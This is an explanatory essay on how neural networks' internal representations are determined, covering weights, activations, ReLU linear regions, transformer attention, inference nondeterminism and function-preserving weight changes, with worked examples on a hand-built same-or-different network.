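# How neural networks' internal representations are determined, and how interpretability should define representation

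## Units, weights, activations and two senses of "representation"

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It works in stages, each producing numbers that the next takes as input. Researchers call these intermediate numbers, or patterns they find among them, the network's *representations*, and say that networks represent edges, dog heads, sentiment or the truth of a statement. The word has a weak sense and a much stronger one, and many disagreements about what happens inside networks come from confusing the two.

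### The parts of a network

A common teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* explains that each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, so an image is a list of 784 numbers. This list is the *input vector*. The University of Oxford lecture slides *Neural Networks* (2025) show a network that passes these numbers through two hidden layers of 16 units each to 10 output units, one per digit.

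A *hidden unit* is one number-producing element between the input and the output (many authors say "neuron"). It takes the numbers $x_i$ that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a *weight* $w_i$, adds up the products, adds one further number $b$, the *bias*, and puts the total through an *activation function* $f$:

$$h = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

A popular choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\max\{z, 0\}$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.2 give a total of 1.3, which is also the output. Inputs of 0.2 and 1 give a total of −1.1, so the output is 0. The kink at zero matters because layers of weighted sums with nothing in between collapse into a single linear transformation, however many layers there are.

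A unit's *activation* is the number it produces on a particular input. The digit network's 13,002 weights and biases stay fixed after training, while its activations change from image to image. The *feature map* of a unit or layer is the function from inputs to activations when the weights are held fixed. The architecture, weights and activation functions together form a *structural description* of the network, which is enough to compute every activation on every input but doesn't specify what any activation means.

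The 16 activations of a hidden layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 16-dimensional space, called the layer's *activation space*. Each image produces one point in this space. Each unit corresponds to one axis, and a weighted combination of units corresponds to a *direction*, which need not be parallel to any axis.

Training sets the 13,002 numbers, and no person chooses them. They start at random values. Training runs labelled examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify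 how models learn, but not what they learn." In this example, the error depends only on the outputs, so nothing in the procedure specifies what any hidden unit should respond to.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the *transformer*, which has the same ingredients in a different arrangement. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. That running vector is the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding $h_0$, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then makes two additions to it: attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network of weighted sums and activation functions, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms what is at each position. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after $\ell$ layers is

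$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where each term stands for what that component added. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the picture of the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because the contributions add up, a component can influence any later one, even many layers on. The individual coordinates of the stream are sums, with no activation function applied to each. For this reason Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically keep the word "neuron" for directions that the architecture itself singles out, for instance by applying an activation function to each, as the MLP does.

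### Why interpretability speaks of representations

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute everything it will do on a given input, but they still lack an explanation they can follow. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares finding one to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. Barez and colleagues define *interpretability* as research that tries to work out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a certain way, whereas other research only records its outputs. *Mechanistic* interpretability looks for the internal computations responsible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the ambition of specifying these computations as explicitly as pseudocode. Much of the motive is safety, because behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and they may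 miss deceptive intent that doesn't appear in the tested outputs.

Researchers talk about representations because a list of multiplications explains very little. In the forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Williams (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates animals from inanimate objects. A researcher would want to know which properties it detects, such as fur, scales or feathers. Detecting fur would explain why it classifies dogs correctly and why it might mistake a fur coat for an animal.

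Barez and colleagues trace findings of this kind to Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn to spread concepts across many units, with single units encoding interpretable features of those concepts. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers of an image classifier detected edges and deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Soon afterwards other groups found units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although no one had trained the networks to mark them. Each finding pairs something inside the network with something outside it, and "representation" refers to that pairing.

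### The engineering sense and the explanatory sense

In everyday machine learning, the word often implies no such pairing. A representation is whatever vector a layer produces or, in the glossary of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the whole vector space those activations form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) states the most permissive version, in which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By this standard, the digit network represents its images even before training, since random weights also yield activations that vary with the image. Many engineers use the word more selectively, for a transformed version of the input that makes later tasks easier. Usefulness then makes one representation better than another, but it does not determine what counts as a representation.

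The loose sense is useful because it lets people measure how compact a layer's code is, or how cleanly it separates different factors of the input, without first settling what representation is. Baker and colleagues make clear that it also has a drawback.

In the engineering sense, a representation cannot be mistaken. If a badly written 4 produces the activations that usually go with a 9, those activations are still a function of that image and represent it as well as any others do. Representations in this sense also lack definite content. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of texture, and if correlation is all that matters, it represents all three. By the same reasoning, a heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past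 sunshine.

The explanatory sense is stricter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define representations as components inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside it, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. On this definition, a state must be about something, and its being about that thing must help explain what the system does. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning researchers use the word more loosely, and suspect that they adopted it because they assumed activations play this fuller role. That seems right, and the assumption can lead a researcher to establish a result in the looser sense but report it in the explanatory one.

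*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the evidence that interpretability claims need, gives a simple example. If a layer's activations can be used to predict whether a language model will refuse a request, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not justify saying that the model represents refusal there. Baker and colleagues distinguish two notions of representation that are stricter than mere information: states that the system *could* use and states that it *does* use. They don't call any of the three notions the correct one, because each serves a different kind of research.

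### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state or structure that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit or a direction in activation space, and the content might be a curve, a dog's head or the property of having fur.

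Interpretability researchers mostly use one word, "feature", for both senses of "representation". Williams's post sets passages from an essay by Olah and colleagues side by side to show this. Olah and colleagues write that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features" and that "features are connected by weights". Weights connect things inside a network, so these features are vehicles. But they also use "feature" for something in the picture, when they describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and insist that it is picking up these separate things and "not some subtle shared feature".

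Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, tend to use "feature" in the content sense. They write of "features of the input", which the network represents as directions. But they also write that curve detectors turn up reliably across vision models "and so are a feature", which applies the word to a part of the network.

Formal definitions of "feature" do not settle whether the word refers to a vehicle or its content. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a feature as any "scalar function of the input", which is close to what a unit computes, and reserves "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can articulate. Elhage and colleagues find the arbitrary-function definition too broad, because it would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". They find a definition based on human-understandable properties too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold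 may respond to a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They settle, loosely, on properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This defines a content by its vehicle, and they admit that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition identifies a feature with a vehicle, but includes a test of the vehicle's content.

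Joshi and colleagues catalogue the meanings now in circulation. In mechanistic interpretability, "feature" may refer to:

- an individual neuron;
- a linear direction in activation space, along which activations vary systematically with some property;
- a dictionary element, meaning one of the directions that a *sparse autoencoder* finds (an auxiliary network that re-describes each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list), which they call the dominant current usage;
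- a component of a *circuit*, a subnetwork that causally accounts for some behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of a re-described activation space, and leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace means anything. Features in all these senses are vehicles. They contrast with the features' counterparts in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that assumes hidden factors in the world generated the data and tries to recover those factors, which are contents. The ambiguity persists even in the glossary Joshi and colleagues wrote to clear it up. To illustrate the use of "feature" for neurons, they quote earlier work in which neurons "correspond to natural 'features' in the input", where the features are contents.

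One reader replied to Williams that the habit may be too entrenched to change, and that a second common ambiguity is subtler and more confusing. This is the ambiguity between features that researchers identify by the local statistics of activations and features they identify by their effect on the whole computation. The point is reasonable, but it concerns how to find vehicles, and stating it clearly requires first separating vehicles from contents.

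### What fixes the vehicle, and what fixes the content

"What features does this network have?" therefore combines two questions. One concerns the vehicle, which is whatever does the representing. The weights and the input determine every activation, but this doesn't explain why training produced these weights rather than others that would give the same outputs, or show which part of the resulting activity is the vehicle. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detects cars. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several units that respond mainly to other things, particularly dogs, so a unit-by-unit search of that layer would not find a clean car detector. Barez and colleagues caution that a search for directions may also be incomplete, because a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one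 of several structures that carry refusal.

The other question concerns the content. Even if everyone agrees on the unit and on its activation for every photograph in a collection, it may still be unclear whether the unit is, in the words of Olah and colleagues, "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" or "an object detector". Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things, and list as candidates its relation to inputs, to behaviour, to training examples, or to other vehicles. Researchers have defined a representation as decodable information, a direction or shape in activation space, a pattern of similarities, a variable the network computes with, or a state with content that can be wrong. These definitions differ largely in which of those relations they count. A structural description is enough to compute the vehicle's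 state on any input, but it is much less clear whether it is also enough to determine the content.

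## How weights and incoming activations fix a hidden unit's response

The formula for one hidden unit extends to whole layers. For an input vector $x$, the calculation runs

$$h_1(x) = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2(x) = \sigma(W_2\, h_1(x) + b_2),$$

and so on up to the output. $W_1$ is a table of the weights into the first hidden layer, with one row for each unit, $b_1$ lists the biases, and $\sigma$ applies the activation function to each entry separately. The function $h_1$ is the feature map of the first layer, $h_2$ is that of the second, and each entry of $h_2$ is the feature map of one unit.

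A second-layer unit's weights determine how it responds to first-layer activations, but its response to the network's input also depends on the first layer's weights. If the first layer's weights changed and the second layer's stayed the same, the second-layer units would respond to different inputs.

### What "response" and "feature map" can mean

A unit's response is a function over all possible photographs, and its activation on any one photograph is a single point on that function. Researchers often summarise the function by the input that excites the unit most. In their course notes, Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace this method to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed searching for

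$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x),$$

the input of fixed length $\rho$ that gives the unit its highest activation. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the search produced lines and curves in particular positions for early units and entire digits for late ones. Such a picture is vivid, but it still shows only one point on the function.

"Feature map" has two other common uses. One comes from convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which slide a small set of weights called a *filter* across the whole image. Engineers call the resulting grid of values a feature map. That grid is a set of activations on one image, whereas $h_1$ is a function defined for every image. The meaning of "neuron" also varies in this literature. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use it for the whole filter, while others use it for one position in the grid and call the grid a channel.

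The other use comes from kernel methods, a family of techniques that compare inputs in pairs. There a feature map is any function $\phi$ from inputs to vectors, and the *kernel*

$$K(x, x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

measures how similar two inputs are once $\phi$ has transformed them. A layer's feature map can serve as $\phi$. The kernel then keeps the dot products between activation vectors and drops the information about which unit produced which number.

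### A network that tells "same" from "different"

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is two pairs of numbers, each number 0 or 1. The network has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal numbers. It has two hidden layers of four ReLU units, one ReLU output and no biases. Geiger and colleagues set the weights directly instead of training the network.

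In the table, A to D stand for the first hidden layer and E to H for the second. The last two columns give the activations on two inputs.

| Unit | Total before ReLU | What makes it active | (1,0,1,1) | (1,0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 - x_2$ | first number above the second | 1 | 1 |
| B | $x_2 - x_1$ | second number above the first | 0 | 0 |
| C | $x_3 - x_4$ | third number above the fourth | 0 | 0 |
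| D | $x_4 - x_3$ | fourth number above the third | 0 | 1 |
| E | A + B − C − D | larger gap in the first pair | 1 | 0 |
| F | C + D − A − B | larger gap in the second pair | 0 | 0 |
| G | A + B | any gap in the first pair | 1 | 1 |
| H | C + D | any gap in the second pair | 0 | 1 |
| Output | E + F − 0.99G − 0.99H | one pair equal, the other unequal | 0.01 | 0 |

For the input (1,0,1,1), the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so only A is active in the first layer. A turns on E and G, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is positive and therefore means "different". For (1,0,0,1), both pairs are unequal, but in opposite directions, so A and D are active. Their contributions to E and F cancel, but G and H both turn on. The output's total is −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero, meaning "same".

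The first layer needs two units per pair because a ReLU unit is silent on one side of its threshold. A responds to a gap in one direction and B to a gap in the other. Since at most one of them is ever positive, their sum is the absolute difference $\lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert$, and this is what G computes. Written in terms of the input, the output's total is

$$\big\lvert\, \lvert x_1-x_2\rvert - \lvert x_3-x_4\rvert \,\big\rvert - 0.99\,\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert - 0.99\,\lvert x_3-x_4\rvert .$$

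*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the same formula, with $1-\epsilon$ in place of 0.99, for a larger version of the network that compares shapes. The last two terms must be negative, because with positive signs (1,0,0,1) would produce 1.98 and the network would classify the pairs as different. The factor must also be slightly less than 1, because at exactly 1 the input (1,0,1,1) would give zero as well.

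The first layer also limits which inputs later units can distinguish. It computes only differences within pairs, so (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,1,1) produce identical first-layer activations, and no later unit can respond to them differently, whatever its weights.

Units E and G have the same best inputs but respond differently to other inputs, so a list of best inputs would not distinguish them. Among inputs of a fixed length, both units respond most strongly along (1,−1,0,0) and (−1,1,0,0). But a difference between the values in the second pair lowers E's response and leaves G's unchanged.

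The table's description of the output, "one pair equal, the other unequal", is correct for all sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones, but not for all real-valued inputs. Let $p$ be the larger gap and $q$ the smaller. The output's total is then $0.01p - 1.99q$, which is positive whenever $q$ is less than $p/199$. On (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs are unequal, so the right answer is "same", but the total is about 0.008 and the network outputs "different". The weights determine the response on every input, including those where the description is wrong.

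### Why a ReLU network is affine near almost every input

An *affine* map takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU unit either passes its total on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as a change to the input doesn't switch any unit on or off, every step in the network is affine, so the whole network is too.

Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, set this out as a recursion. Let $a_\ell$ be the totals in layer $\ell$ before ReLU, and let $z_\ell$ be a list with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then $a_\ell = C_\ell\, x + d_\ell$, where

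$$C_\ell = W_\ell\,\mathrm{diag}(z_{\ell-1})\,C_{\ell-1}, \qquad d_\ell = W_\ell\,\mathrm{diag}(z_{\ell-1})\,d_{\ell-1} + b_\ell,$$

starting from $C_1 = W_1$ and $d_1 = b_1$. Multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(z_{\ell-1})$ deletes the contribution of every inactive unit. What remains is an ordinary product of weight matrices.

The lists $z_\ell$ for all hidden layers together form the input's *activation pattern*. Inputs with the same pattern make up a convex region with flat sides, and within that region one affine map gives every unit's total. The input therefore selects the map, by determining which units are active, and the map is then applied to that same input.

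Unit E in the same-or-different network shows the effect. Where $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_3 > x_4$, units A and C are active and E's total is $x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + x_4$. Where $x_1 < x_2$ and $x_3 > x_4$, B is active instead of A and the total is $-x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + x_4$. Raising $x_1$ therefore raises E's total in the first region and lowers it in the second, although the weights are the same. E has a different template in each region, whereas a first-layer unit has a single template, its row of weights, for all inputs.

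The boundaries between regions also become more complicated with depth. A first-layer unit switches on along a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) works through a network with two inputs, first-layer totals $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and one second-layer unit whose total is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 1.$$

Three units could have eight on-off patterns, but only seven occur, because when both first-layer units are off, the second-layer unit's total is −1 and it stays off too. The second-layer unit switches on along a line with two kinks. Between the kinks, the line is vertical at $x_1 = \tfrac12$. It turns diagonal at each kink, where it meets a first-layer boundary.

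"Almost every input" excludes the boundaries, where some unit's total is exactly zero. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) calls these inputs critical points. They occupy no volume, so an input drawn at random from a continuous range will almost never land on one. However, all sixteen zero-one inputs that the hand-built network was designed for lie on boundaries. If a pair is equal, its two first-layer units have totals of exactly zero, and if both pairs are unequal, E and F do. So no single affine map gives every unit's total around any of these inputs. The output itself can still be affine there. Near (1,0,0,1), for example, it is constantly zero. The totals are exactly zero because the network applies whole-number weights to whole-number inputs, and trained weights will rarely cancel exactly.

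Biases affect the shape of the regions. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) explains that in networks without biases, the regions are cones that spread out from the origin, and every hidden unit's value is linear on each cone. Doubling the input to such a network doubles every activation without switching any unit on or off.

### How context changes a token's activation

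Transformers don't fit this picture, because attention multiplies activations by one another. In outline, an attention head at position $i$ in a text adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i}\exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $h_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $d$ is the length of the vectors in the dot product. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ stay fixed after training. The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much the head takes from each earlier position, and the head computes them afresh for every text. Many authors call the shares "attention weights", which is unfortunate, since they are activations.

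A token's activation above the first layer is therefore a function of the token and all the text before it. Barez and colleagues describe a simple case, the *induction circuit*. Suppose a text contains "Green Lake" and later "Green" again. A *previous-token head* writes information about each token into the position after it, so the activation at "Lake" includes information about "Green". When "Green" recurs, an *induction head* in a later layer uses this information to attend to the position of "Lake" and raises the score for "Lake". If the text had said "Salt Lake", the activation at "Lake" would have been different, and the induction head wouldn't have attended to it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that pass on longer chains of preceding tokens, so that induction heads can match more of the preceding text.

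This is one mechanism behind *in-context learning*, in which models acquire new associations from the text they are given without updating their weights (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*). Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested how far context can move the activations of a familiar word, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring squares, wrote down the word at each step, and gave the model the resulting list, which did not mention the grid.

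For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations from its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two *principal components*). The plot showed no grid when the list was short, but with a long enough list, the words in layer 26 formed a recognisable grid, with neighbours on the invisible board next to each other. When the experimenters arranged the words in a ring instead, the plot showed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides of the ring, where the experimenters had put them.

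A two-dimensional plot can mislead, so they also measured the structure in the full activation space with the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. The energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word improved sharply. It would also fall if all the words collapsed to a single point, but the plots rule that out, and the result held, with more noise, after they standardised the activations. Nor did the accuracy curve match what a model would achieve by repeating neighbours it had already seen.

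Days of the week gave a more mixed result. Earlier work had found that language models arrange them in a circle. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in scrambled order, the Monday-to-Sunday circle remained in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled order.

Park and colleagues describe this as the model reorganising its representations. That fairly describes the activations, but the feature map stayed the same while the experimenters changed its input by supplying a longer text. The experiment rules out the idea that a word has one activation in a given layer, which a researcher could look up without specifying the context.

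Later work also found this geometry but leaves its role less certain. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two different graphs and found both layouts at once, in perpendicular parts of activation space. When they replaced late-layer activations with those from another run, that run's preference for one graph transferred almost fully. They conclude that the model infers the graph's structure alongside using induction circuits. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the main finding in the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, though with some graphs the structure formed early and then degraded. It also found that the models often couldn't use the new layout flexibly.

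### How exact the determination is

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even though the network's weights and input fix its activations. Most of this variation comes from *sampling*. After the network scores the possible next tokens, a separate step draws one at random, favoring those with higher scores. The draw happens after the prompt's activations have been computed, so it doesn't change them. It does affect later activations, because the chosen token becomes part of the next input.

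Setting the *temperature* to zero removes the random draw, since the system then always takes the highest-scoring token. Even at this setting, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 distinct answers from 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

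The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A unit's total may have thousands of terms, and the order in which a graphics processor adds them depends partly on *batch size*, the number of requests it handles together. On a public server, batch size varies with traffic. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

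Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing only the batch size typically shifted the activation vector at the last prompt token by about 1 per cent of its length in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, nearly all the vectors from two of the three models stayed identical to the last bit. The error barely grew from one layer to the next.

A shift of 1 per cent can still reverse a near-tie between two tokens. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of texts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs were producing different tokens. Once the tokens differ, the runs have different inputs, so their activations differ by far more than rounding alone would produce. These differences can also change benchmark scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025)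 ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found almost no true randomness once the settings were fixed. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the processor model, software, number format, division of work between processors and batch size were held constant. The number of other requests in the batch could affect the result, but their content never did. The exceptions were certain routines for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order the processor's parallel threads finish. Cankaya also wrote a program for an ordinary CPU that reproduces every bit of a transformer's intermediate values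 as several graphics processors would compute them.

*BlockLock* (2026) reports that on one type of processor, the default attention routine produced different texts from the same prompt over four runs, even with one request at a time. Disabling that routine restored exact agreement. Fixed settings therefore seem to be enough for repeatable output on most current software, but not all of it. Matching results across different machines is harder still. *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls this "bitwise reproducibility" and treats it as separate from determinism on a single machine, which doesn't guarantee it.

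A structural description thus fixes each unit's response exactly in ideal arithmetic. Predicting the last bits on a real machine also requires knowing how that machine rounds and in what order it adds. How much this matters depends on the claim. Khatri trained small models to classify texts from the activations, and numerical differences changed only 0.076 per cent of their classifications at the end of the prompt. Rounding affects claims about which activations lie closest together somewhat more, because it can reorder neighbours that are almost equally near. In bfloat16, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after a change of batch size overlapped by about 95 per cent.

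## How one input-output function can have many hidden representations

A network's weights and input determine its activations. Many settings of the weights give the same input-output function but can produce very different hidden activations, so even knowing a network's output on every possible input isn't enough to work out what its hidden units do.

### Changes of weights that leave every output the same

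A change of weights that leaves a network's input-output function unchanged is a *function-preserving transformation*. The simplest is swapping two units. Suppose we swap units A and B in the hand-built same-or-different network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer receives the same weighted sums as before, but the first two entries of every activation vector are swapped. This works with any activation function, and a layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orderings.

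ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Multiplying A's incoming weights and any bias by 10 multiplies its activation by 10, since $\max\{10z, 0\} = 10\max\{z, 0\}$. Dividing A's outgoing weights by 10 then keeps its contributions to E, F and G the same. Any positive factor works.

An engineer can also duplicate a unit, keeping the same incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. A researcher who recorded the layer might find that the added unit responds to something quite interpretable, although no output depends on it.

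Permuting units leaves the dot product between any two activation vectors unchanged. The other three transformations generally change it, along with any conclusion about which inputs have similar activations.

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, allow much more. With one hidden layer and no biases, the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacement

$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

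leaves the product $W_2 W_1$ as it was, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels in the middle. The activations change from $h$ to $Qh$.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output that adds the inputs together:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (1 \;\; 1), \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the change, the activations on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the inputs themselves. They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0. Afterwards the activations are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), and the cosine similarity is

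$$\frac{100 - 0.01}{100 + 0.01} \approx 0.9998.$$

The new output weights are 0.1 and 10, so the outputs are still 2 and 0. Swapping the two factors in $Q$ would give a cosine of about −0.9998 and leave the outputs unchanged. So the same function can have activations that are unrelated, nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

This $Q$ only rescales units by positive factors, so it would also work with ReLU units, and the cosine would then go from 0.71 to 0.99995. A $Q$ that mixes units generally wouldn't work, because mixing the totals before the ReLU changes which ones the ReLU sets to zero. A transformer's residual stream is closer to the linear case, since no activation function acts on its coordinates. If we ignore the transformer's rescaling step, we could apply any invertible $Q$ to the stream and adjust every component that reads from it or writes to it, without changing any output.

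### How much freedom a linear network has

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible squared error on its training data. They assumed only that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

The freedom goes beyond $Q$, because training data may not constrain every direction of the input. Some directions help to predict the answer, some vary in the data but are irrelevant to the answer, and some never appear in the data. If the columns of $X$ are the training inputs and the columns of $H$ are the corresponding activations, every solution has

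$$H = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top X + \Gamma P X.$$

Here $V$ lists the input directions that the best linear prediction uses, and $S$ gives how strongly it uses each. $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. $P$ selects the irrelevant directions, and $\Gamma$ maps them into the hidden layer. $\Gamma$ can be almost any matrix, as long as the output weights can cancel what it adds.

Braun and colleagues compare hidden layers by their *similarity matrix* $H^\top H$, which holds the dot product between the activations for each pair of training inputs. They divide solutions into four classes by what each minimises in addition to the training error.

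| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, the size of the whole input-output map | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, the size of the activations and output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, the size of all the weights | Yes |

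All least-squares solutions compute the same map, both on the training data and outside it, but their similarity matrices can take almost any form. Testing outputs on more inputs therefore can't determine which hidden representation a network uses.

To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. Each item's input was a random vector, and the network had to output the item's place in the hierarchy. They found a solution with the lowest possible error in which the hidden activations, laid out as a table of 16 units by 16 items, formed a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these activations had plenty of structure, but none of it came from the hierarchy.

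In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items closer in the hierarchy had more similar activations, as researchers usually hope. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarity matrix also reflected chance resemblances between the random input vectors. The two classes of solution therefore determine different similarity matrices for the same task. Neither determines what an individual unit does, because any rotation or reflection of activation space preserves all the dot products.

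### What noise rules out

Networks often seem to have hidden layers that mirror their task, even though other representations could compute the same function. Braun and colleagues tested whether some practical advantage could lead networks to the ones that mirror the task.

Accuracy on new data doesn't determine the hidden representation, because the solutions that minimise the error on a second, unseen dataset still allow arbitrary similarity matrices. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't determine it either. If random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each input coordinate, the expected error rises by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which depends only on the product of the weights. This increase favours least-squares solutions, but it is the same for any two hidden layers that give the same product.

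Noise in the weights does distinguish between them. An error in an output weight does more damage when the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight does more damage when the output weights that follow are large. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

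which only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise.

For the two-unit adding network with training inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), this sum is 6 before the change and about 300 after it, so the changed network is about fifty times more sensitive to errors in its weights. The smallest possible sum is 4, and networks that reach it have zero activation on (1, −1), where the correct output is zero.

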